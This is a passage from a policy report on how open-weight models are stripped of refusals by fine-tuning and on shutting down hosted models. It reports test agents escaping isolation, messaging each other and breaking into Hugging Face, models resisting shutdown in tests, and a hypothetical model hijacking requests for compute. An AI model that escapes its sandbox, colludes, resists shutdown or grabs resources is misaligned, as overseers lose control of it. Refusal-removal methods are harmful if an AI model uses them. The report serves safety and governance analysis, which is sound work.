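*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, affected its answers to harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' average harmfulness was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious changes. The researchers had searched for the most damaging training settings, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters would probably see a smaller effect. But the hospital might not notice it, because it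 would test the model on discharge letters and not on harmful requests.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

If Larkfield sells fine-tuning as a service, the hospital uploads its examples, Larkfield runs the training, and the changed model stays on Larkfield's servers. Larkfield can search the examples for harmful ones before training and mix in examples of refusals during training. Afterwards, it can send the new model the same harmful requests it used to test the original. If the new model refuses them less reliably, Larkfield can repair it or decline to run it.

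Checks on fine-tuning can fail. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) put the cost of removing GPT-4's trained refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service at under $245. Preparing the training examples cost about $180, and the other $63 was an estimate because OpenAI did not yet generally offer fine-tuning for GPT-4. Companies now screen the data customers upload, but Hossain and colleagues describe research in which harmful training data got past the screening.

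Screening training data is difficult for the same reason as filtering requests, because an example can look innocent on its own. If the screening fails, the changed model still runs behind Larkfield's classifiers, and Larkfield's staff can still review the account's records. A customer who trains the refusals away removes only one of the four layers that protect a hosted model. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, so Larkfield may have to readjust any probe that reads them, which it can do because it has the weights. It can also delete the customer's version once it discovers that the refusals are gone.

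### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Larkfield can't do any of this for the student who downloaded the weights. The student doesn't upload any data for Larkfield to screen, and Larkfield never receives the changed model to test. Even if Larkfield had included a classifier in the download, the student could choose not to run it.

In 2024 Brookings wrote that determined individuals could remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported matching figures from a test on Llama 3 70B using a single graphics processor. According to the same paper, the processor time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. SB 1047 set a minimum cost of $10 million for counting a fine-tuned copy, which is four million times $2.50.

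Brookings cited the estimate when discussing reasonable care. If a model has dangerous abilities and anyone can strip its safeguards so cheaply, a jury might decide that publishing it without restrictions was careless. The estimate is now more than two years old and covers only the price of removing refusals, not whether Llama 3 could have helped anyone cause a catastrophe without them.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to pay even $2.50 to remove them, because someone else has already done it and shared the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also reports that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

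### What TamperBench measured

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a common set of tests, because researchers had tested their defences in ways that made the results hard to compare. Researchers often claimed that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. When other researchers attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps.

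The team tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The team made nine kinds of change to each model. Two were harmless fine-tuning, six were hostile fine-tuning, and the ninth altered the model's internal values while it was running, without changing its weights. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and change, as a determined attacker might.

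An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The main results include only changes that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. Without this limit, a badly damaged model could look dangerous. For example, the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent, which would make it much less useful to an attacker.

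All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of change. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker wouldn't have needed to find the best method, because the same models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious changes.

Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same kind of attack.

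The added defences made little difference. One of them, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing afterwards. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

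Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences each left the average score under malicious changes within 0.04 of the score without a defence. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and attackers could still get harmful answers from those models.

The result was more encouraging when the team used a weaker attack, limiting the fine-tuning to 64 steps and making only 2 percent of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, which the team had adjusted to this attack, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41.

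Larkfield can't impose such limits on someone who has the weights, but it can impose similar ones on customers of its own service by capping the length of training and screening out most of the harmful examples. A defence that barely protects a downloaded model may therefore be worth adding to a hosted one.

TamperBench mainly measures whether a model will answer harmful requests. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, but a convincing recipe for a nerve agent may not work. A score of 0.9 shows that the model no longer refuses, but it doesn't show that a model with 8 billion weights can give instructions accurate enough to help someone poison people.

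Defences of this kind can also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests against two of these defences from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't help an attacker make a weapon if the model never learned how to make one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch on data from which they had removed texts on dual-use biology. An attacker would have to teach such a model the missing biology, which should take far more fine-tuning than removing its refusals.

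The team's filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, which decided whether each one contained knowledge the team wanted to exclude. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

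The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. Many were harmless, but the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team compared the filtered models with one trained on the unfiltered data, and with versions of that model protected by "circuit breaking", a form of additional training applied afterwards. Circuit breaking changes a model so that dangerous texts produce activations unrelated to their earlier ones, while harmless texts produce much the same activations as before. This makes it difficult for the model to use its stored information about the dangerous subject.

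The team measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team removed questions that models could guess from the answer choices alone. It also used a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

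Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, and neither noticeably affected general knowledge. The differences appeared under attack:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | No gain in dangerous knowledge | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on dual-use biology, up to 10,000 steps | Substantial resistance | Much less resistance |
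| A passage containing the answer supplied with the question | Model answered well | Model did badly |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied passage together | Protection failed | Protection failed |

The longest attack used about 300 million tokens of biology text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with the existing defences. The hospital could also fine-tune a filtered model on its letters without accidentally restoring knowledge of weapons, because the letters wouldn't contain any.

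But running 10,000 steps takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

The researchers think a real attacker would find good training data harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material could be harder to put together than this fairly harmless one. This seems reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers gave their simulated attacker the data. A group with trained biologists might also find the work much easier than a lone amateur would.

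Filtering has also done well in later studies. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In that study, removing viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and the larger models' performance declined more.

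Besides leaving out texts on a subject, developers can train a model to predict such texts badly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. To make the model predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. However, that model had only a billion weights, and Larkfield could hardly exclude medicine from a model it hoped to sell to hospitals.

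### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. A person could supply similar knowledge to Larkfield's model by connecting it to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summaries, but this protection failed once the team also fine-tuned the model.

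O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the papers can also read them. This is convincing for their questions, which they designed to be easy for someone without training to answer from the summary, but less so for a plan that combines 30 papers, where most of the difficulty is understanding how the papers fit together. Their test didn't measure how well a filtered model would help with that.

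The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering also seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Removing abusive texts therefore doesn't reliably make a model polite.

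Computer security may be one of the hardest subjects to filter. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because the skills for attacking and defending software are so closely connected. Filtering could therefore help a developer more against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, both of which are on SB 1047's list of harms.

How thoroughly the data is filtered also matters. OpenAI removed some dangerous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability for which the company had not cut biology data in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, which suggests that the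 reduction had little effect. A model can presumably still learn a fact when half the documents that mention it remain, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly all such documents.

Nobody has published a comparable success on a model nearly as capable as the best ones. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and the team stopped training the unfiltered one soon after it could answer half of the public WMDP-Bio questions. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need stricter filters. A model might also work out a missing fact from harmless ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. It recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

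Filtering also affects honest users, because vaccine scientists need some of the same virology as poisoners. For hosted models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. Larkfield could run both on its servers. It could also publish the filtered weights and keep the unfiltered weights private, although scientists who wanted the unfiltered model would then have to use Larkfield's service.

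### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, its developer can estimate how much harm outsiders could do by fine-tuning it. The developer removes the refusals from a private copy, trains that copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, and measures how well it performs. If even this version can't do much harm, publishing the weights may be acceptable.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant training data, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. With some further reinforcement learning, the team got the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

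For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions and solve laboratory problems from experts. For cybersecurity, it used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The team measured the results against OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be under the threshold. The biology version scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it was a point ahead. On a set of outside tests, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using the browser.

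The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Even before the training, the model never refused the test problems, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the hardest competition puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine could make that many tries, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

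OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal committee reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either subject, even after this training. Outside experts also carried out a check and made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent. It did not adopt a recommendation to test the model with better supporting software across all the evaluations.

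The AI Alliance had objected that SB 1047's early exemption would be nearly impossible to obtain, because a developer had to count abilities that appeared only after outside experts had changed the model. OpenAI partly answered this objection by showing that a company can at least investigate such abilities before it publishes a model. A developer that only measures how often the unaltered model refuses requests learns very little about the versions that third parties will make.

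But the test can't rule out that someone else will do better than OpenAI's researchers did. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try training the model on the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed.

The result also covers only what was possible in August 2025. The tools and data for changing the weights improve after release, and OpenAI can't recall the copies. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss-120b that month can use it today with any training method or software that has appeared since. Larkfield could repeat its tests every year, but if a later test went badly, it could only warn people.

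OpenAI also found that its model would not add much to the danger from models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give rival models the same hostile training.

This kind of comparison is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over a series of them. If every company publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can say it has added almost no risk, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

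Even a perfect worst-case test would only show how dangerous a model could become, without making it safer to release. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss-120b largely because the model wasn't good enough at the dangerous tasks. If the fine-tuned version had reached the High threshold, the company would have had a strong reason to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the threshold if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will then need new methods. Given Anthropic's own assessment of Fable 5's biological abilities, a test like OpenAI's seems unlikely to justify publishing that model's weights.

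### Where the premise holds

The critics' premise that people outside the company can change the model is true of a hosted model only to the extent that the company lets them. Larkfield can refuse to sell fine-tuning. If it offers the service, some harmful training data will probably get through, but Larkfield can test the result, keep its classifiers running and withdraw a bad version. Customers can still connect the model to tools that Larkfield has never seen. Larkfield still can't guarantee that nobody will misuse the hosted model, mainly because of jailbreaks and users who hide their purposes, and retraining adds comparatively little to that risk.

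The developer of an open-weight model should assume that somebody will remove its trained refusals within days of release, and that others will then be able to download the altered copy. The developer therefore can't count on those refusals to stop someone determined to misuse the model.

The AI Alliance's stronger claim, that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything", is true in principle, but the Alliance doesn't account for the effort required. With a few dozen examples, an attacker can restore a model's willingness to answer. Teaching the model a science that its developer carefully left out of the training data takes far more text, and perhaps expert help in choosing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A developer of open weights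 can try to increase the effort required and publish an estimate of it, but can't guarantee that nobody will make that effort.

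## Shutting down a hosted model

Larkfield holds every copy of its hosted model, or has a contract with the cloud company that does, so a promise to shut that model down looks easy to keep. Its engineers could switch the servers off quickly. But somebody first has to know that they should, and other software may carry on afterwards. A complete shutdown has nine steps:

1. detecting that something is wrong;
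2. tracing the problem to a particular model;
3. deciding what to do;
4. refusing new requests;
5. ending jobs that are already running, including agents, which are programs that use a model to act on its own over many steps;
6. cutting off access through cloud partners;
7. moving services that depend on the model to a fallback;
8. confirming that the model has stopped;
9. restarting it, if it is safe to do so.

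Two events in 2026 tested different parts of this sequence. In June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the U.S. export-control directive, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Finding out which model to stop

Larkfield's security staff are best placed to notice a problem because they can search the records of every account, but they may still hear about it from somebody else. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for dealing with models that prove dangerous after release. (This O'Brien is a policy researcher, not the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*.) The plan's sources of warnings include customers' complaints, outside researchers, news reports and repeated tests of the released model.

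Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Staff who see false alarms all day may dismiss a real one, and a patient attacker can space out the parts of an attack so that nobody connects them.

Automatic triggers can also miss failures. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions, at first in about 15 percent of cases and an hour later in about 30 percent. The company's software suspends most access once customers mark 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. But most answers go straight into other software, so people see only about a tenth of the bad ones. Even if all of those people complained, the trigger would not fire until about 30 percent of answers were bad.

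The developer must also establish that its own model is causing the harm. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and that 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff there noticed the break-in and ended it, but they couldn't tell who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after four days, by Perez's count.

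Until then, OpenAI's control of its servers was of little use against the attack, because the company had not connected the attack with its own test. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off, so they might have gone on to another target.

When the attack was traced to OpenAI, its scale was not yet clear. The first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal in the test. On 26 August, reports by OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research revealed that multiple agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. A company that relied on the first account might have stopped one agent and assumed the attack was over.

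If an agent running on Larkfield's model broke into a bank's systems, the bank would probably see connections from an unfamiliar computer and nothing to identify the model. It would have to guess which developers to call, and each of them would have to search its records for matching activity. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep track of who can use each model, how, and on whose machines. Such a list would shorten Larkfield's search, but only once someone had contacted Larkfield.

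### Measures short of a shutdown

Once Larkfield knows that its model is involved, it does not have to choose between doing nothing and switching everything off. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups:

| Response | Examples | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account or a group, or keep access only for an approved list | The people blocked, or everyone not on the list |
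| Limit how often people use the model | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Mostly heavy users |
| Restrict what the model can do | Filter more answers, withdraw fine-tuned versions, shorten the text it can take into account, limit how far it acts alone | People who need those abilities |
| Restrict what people use it for | Ban high-stakes applications, or disconnect tools such as web browsing | Deployers in those fields |
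| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until outsiders have reviewed it | Everyone |

Companies can combine these. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. Customers build agents that were impractical under the old limit, and some use them to run a political destabilisation campaign and hunt for trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

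Developers can act early more easily when they have milder options than a shutdown. Larkfield's staff might hesitate for days over withdrawing a model that thousands of firms rely on, but they could tighten a filter the same afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest requiring little evidence for mild measures and much more for a shutdown.

A partial measure works only if the company can separate the dangerous users from the rest. In a third scenario, attackers learn to get past a company's filters faster than its engineers can fix them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws it from everyone. These scenarios show how the options fit together, but they are not evidence that the options would work, because the company in each one has the right information and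 a plan for using it.

### Who decides

Many of the people who notice a problem won't have the authority to withdraw the model. An analyst at Larkfield would tell the head of security, who might have to consult the chief executive, lawyers and the government. Any of these people may be asleep or want more evidence. They also know that a shutdown will cost the company money and may send customers to competitors that keep a similar model running.

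O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who has the authority to make each decision. Software should act alone when a person would react too slowly, such as when a model is about to give out the design of a pathogen. For other decisions, a company can let several people stop the model independently, as Toyota did with the Andon cord, which any worker could pull to halt the production line. In the scenario with the unrelated answers, the trouble starts after 1 a.m., and by 5 a.m. the night team has worked out that something has hijacked customers' requests. The team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it.

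People who have a stop button may not press it when they should. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden halt can injure riders. An employee who could withdraw Larkfield's model on her own would have to weigh the risk of failing to stop it against the risk of stopping it needlessly, probably with less information than an escalator passenger has.

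### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The decision in June was unusual because the government made it and the company disagreed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the written order arrived. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the phone calls before the order. Several of the later times come from notices that companies posted for their customers. All times in the table are U.S. Eastern.

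| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive raises the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards with the White House |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes |
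| 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives |
| About 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, a maker of office software, says that it has disabled Fable 5 in its product |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, a web-hosting company, tells customers why their requests are failing |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of U.S. organisations |
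| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The 90-minute deadline comes from one source at Anthropic and refers to a demand made by telephone. The source said the government gave no details beyond a "national security threat". That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the directive arrived, and the model was still running at the time. The government's side gave a different account. Digital Today, relaying a report by Politico, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took their call only after about an hour and a quarter. The two accounts may describe different requests on the same day.

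The written order is a better starting point for measuring speed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Access ended a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Some of that time presumably went to reading the order and deciding how to comply, so engineers with a rehearsed plan could probably have been faster. It is unclear whether four and a half hours would have been "prompt" under SB 1047, and it could be far too long during a fast-moving attack.

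The directive applied only to foreign nationals, so on paper it was a restriction on users, not a shutdown. It covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company could exclude all foreigners only by cutting off access for everyone.

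In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have had to collect proof of citizenship from its customers beforehand in case the government issued such an order. Anthropic said the withdrawal affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

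The company objected mainly to the evidence. It said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models. That is probably true, since no developer claims that its safeguards resist every jailbreak. But it doesn't follow that a government must wait for proof of harm before ordering a pause. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thought there had been no jailbreak, but still held that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand this, provided it has a good reason.

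Anthropic clearly had the technical ability to withdraw the models. In Perez's analysis, the parties disagreed about who had the authority to order a stop, what evidence would justify one, and whose judgment of the model's safety should count. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raise similar questions in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* about the kill switches lawmakers now want, and think the answers are still dangerously unclear.

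After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners, Amazon among them, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

According to Anthropic, the bypass in the Amazon report would have scored low on at least the first of these, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might shorten the next dispute, but it would not settle who makes the final decision. The companies writing the scale would also lose business if a score were high.

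### Ending what is already running

Larkfield's engineers can refuse new requests by changing a setting at the point where requests enter the system. They have to do this for every route to the model, and a large developer has many. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its API, its chat service, a programming tool and an assistant for office work, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a developer missed one route, anyone who knew about that route could still use the model.

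Larkfield has to refuse new requests and also cancel long jobs that are already running. A chat answer finishes within moments, but a customer may have submitted 100,000 documents to be processed overnight. After cancelling these jobs, Larkfield has to tell the customers which of their documents are unfinished.

Agents are harder to shut down, because the model is only one part of an agent. The surrounding program may run on a customer's computer, where it keeps the passwords and the half-finished work. If Larkfield refuses its requests, the program can send them to another model. Something similar happened in June, when Notion disabled Fable 5 and switched the customers' agents that used it to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the notice copied in Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Nobody had complained about those agents, so this was a sensible way to keep customers' work going. But if the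 agents themselves had been dangerous, withdrawing the model would not have stopped them.

Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. He also mentions stops built into computer chips. Someone other than the developer often controls these stops. For example, if an agent has the password to a hospital's records system, the hospital must cancel the password. Perez would therefore require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Some models have acted to avoid being shut down in controlled tests, so a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

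### Cloud partners

When a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, Larkfield has to ask that company to shut it down. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a notice in which Amazon's cloud service said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon had good reason to agree because it was a business partner and had itself reported the bypass. A partner in another country, or one in a dispute over fees, might want its lawyers to review the request first.

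Ansari says regulators should plan for deployers who lie about which model they are running. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners that hold the weights and to sign contracts that let developers restrict access. A contract lets Larkfield sue a partner that refuses, but the partner could still keep the model running. Most cloud companies would probably comply within hours, because their business depends on developers trusting them with weights.

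Customers who use a model through a reseller can lose access hours before they learn why. Netlify resold access to several models through a single gateway. It explained the failing requests more than six hours after users had lost Fable 5, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). This delay did not prolong any danger, because the model was already unavailable. But a customer whose software had broken overnight would have spent those hours looking for a fault in its own code.

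### The harm a sudden stop can do

Perez compares how four systems are stopped. An escalator has a single stop button that anyone may press, and pressing it is generally safe. A chemical plant has to shut down in a fixed order, because an abrupt stop can cause the leak that the operators are trying to prevent. On a railway, halting one train affects the others, so staff have to coordinate across the network. An AI agent's work is spread over models, tools, cloud services and users, each with a different owner.

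Shutting down Larkfield's model is like stopping the escalator for somebody chatting on its website, but may be closer to stopping the chemical plant for the hospital. If the hospital uses the model only to draft discharge letters, doctors will have to write the letters themselves and some patients will go home late. If it also uses the model to check drug doses or to decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first, even a short gap could injure someone, especially if the software around the model doesn't alert staff that nothing is checking the doses.

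O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cost lives in some industries, but they give no example of one that has. The June withdrawal is weak evidence either way. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have built an essential service on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the loss as deeply jarring for developers and early adopters, which is much less serious than an injury. Earlier withdrawals are equally weak evidence, because Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many services depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for two years would be a much harder test.

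The harm from a shutdown depends mostly on whether the deployer has a fallback ready. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They want developers to require fallback plans in their contracts, and to call safety-critical customers first when a shutdown is coming. The hospital would have to test its fallback from time to time, since nurses who have not calculated a dose by hand for a year will be slow at it. Larkfield would also need enough spare computing capacity to run the older model for everyone who switched to it at once.

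An older model is not always a safe fallback. In the hijacked-requests scenario, Larkfield discovers that the model itself had taken over other customers' requests to get more computing power. Larkfield then refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same tendency. A hospital whose only plan was to use last year's version would then have no working system. Larkfield could instead keep the faulty model running for the hospital alone, but an attacker might get in through the hospital's account. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI in the first place may be wiser than relying on a fallback.

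### Confirming the stop and restarting

Larkfield's engineers can check a shutdown on their own servers by sending test requests through every route and confirming no machine is still producing answers. On a partner's servers, they can test only the routes customers use and have to rely on the partner for the rest. H.R. 9917 would add a check by officials.

Public status pages are a poor way to confirm when a model is unavailable. Anthropic's notice, as copied in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), appeared about an hour before users lost access to Fable 5, by Axios' estimate. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model became available again.

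Restarting a model requires another decision, and often a repair. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident, for example by suspending an account, from removing its cause, which may mean retraining the model and then testing that the repair has not created new faults. They recommend setting a very high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and having outsiders test it first. They also warn about contracts that promise customers a minimum amount of running time, which give the developer a reason to restart too early unless they make an exception for emergencies.

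Anthropic restored access in stages. Some U.S. organisations got Mythos 5 back after the approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July after a little over 18 days offline. Access through the cloud partners was to follow as quickly as possible. Perez notes that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return.

The evidence for the restart is odd. Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported bypass, and the company says that testers at the Commerce Department found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce the danger. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

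### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Two episodes can't show whether harmful AI systems usually get stopped. Perez tried to find out from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version, which he used, contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 using the same fixed instructions. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had registered before applying them, and decided some of the hard cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

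In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count, so the fatal crash in 2016 of a Tesla on Autopilot is among the 972, although an investigation followed. In the other 241 incidents, these were the means that stopped the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay | 76 |
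| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

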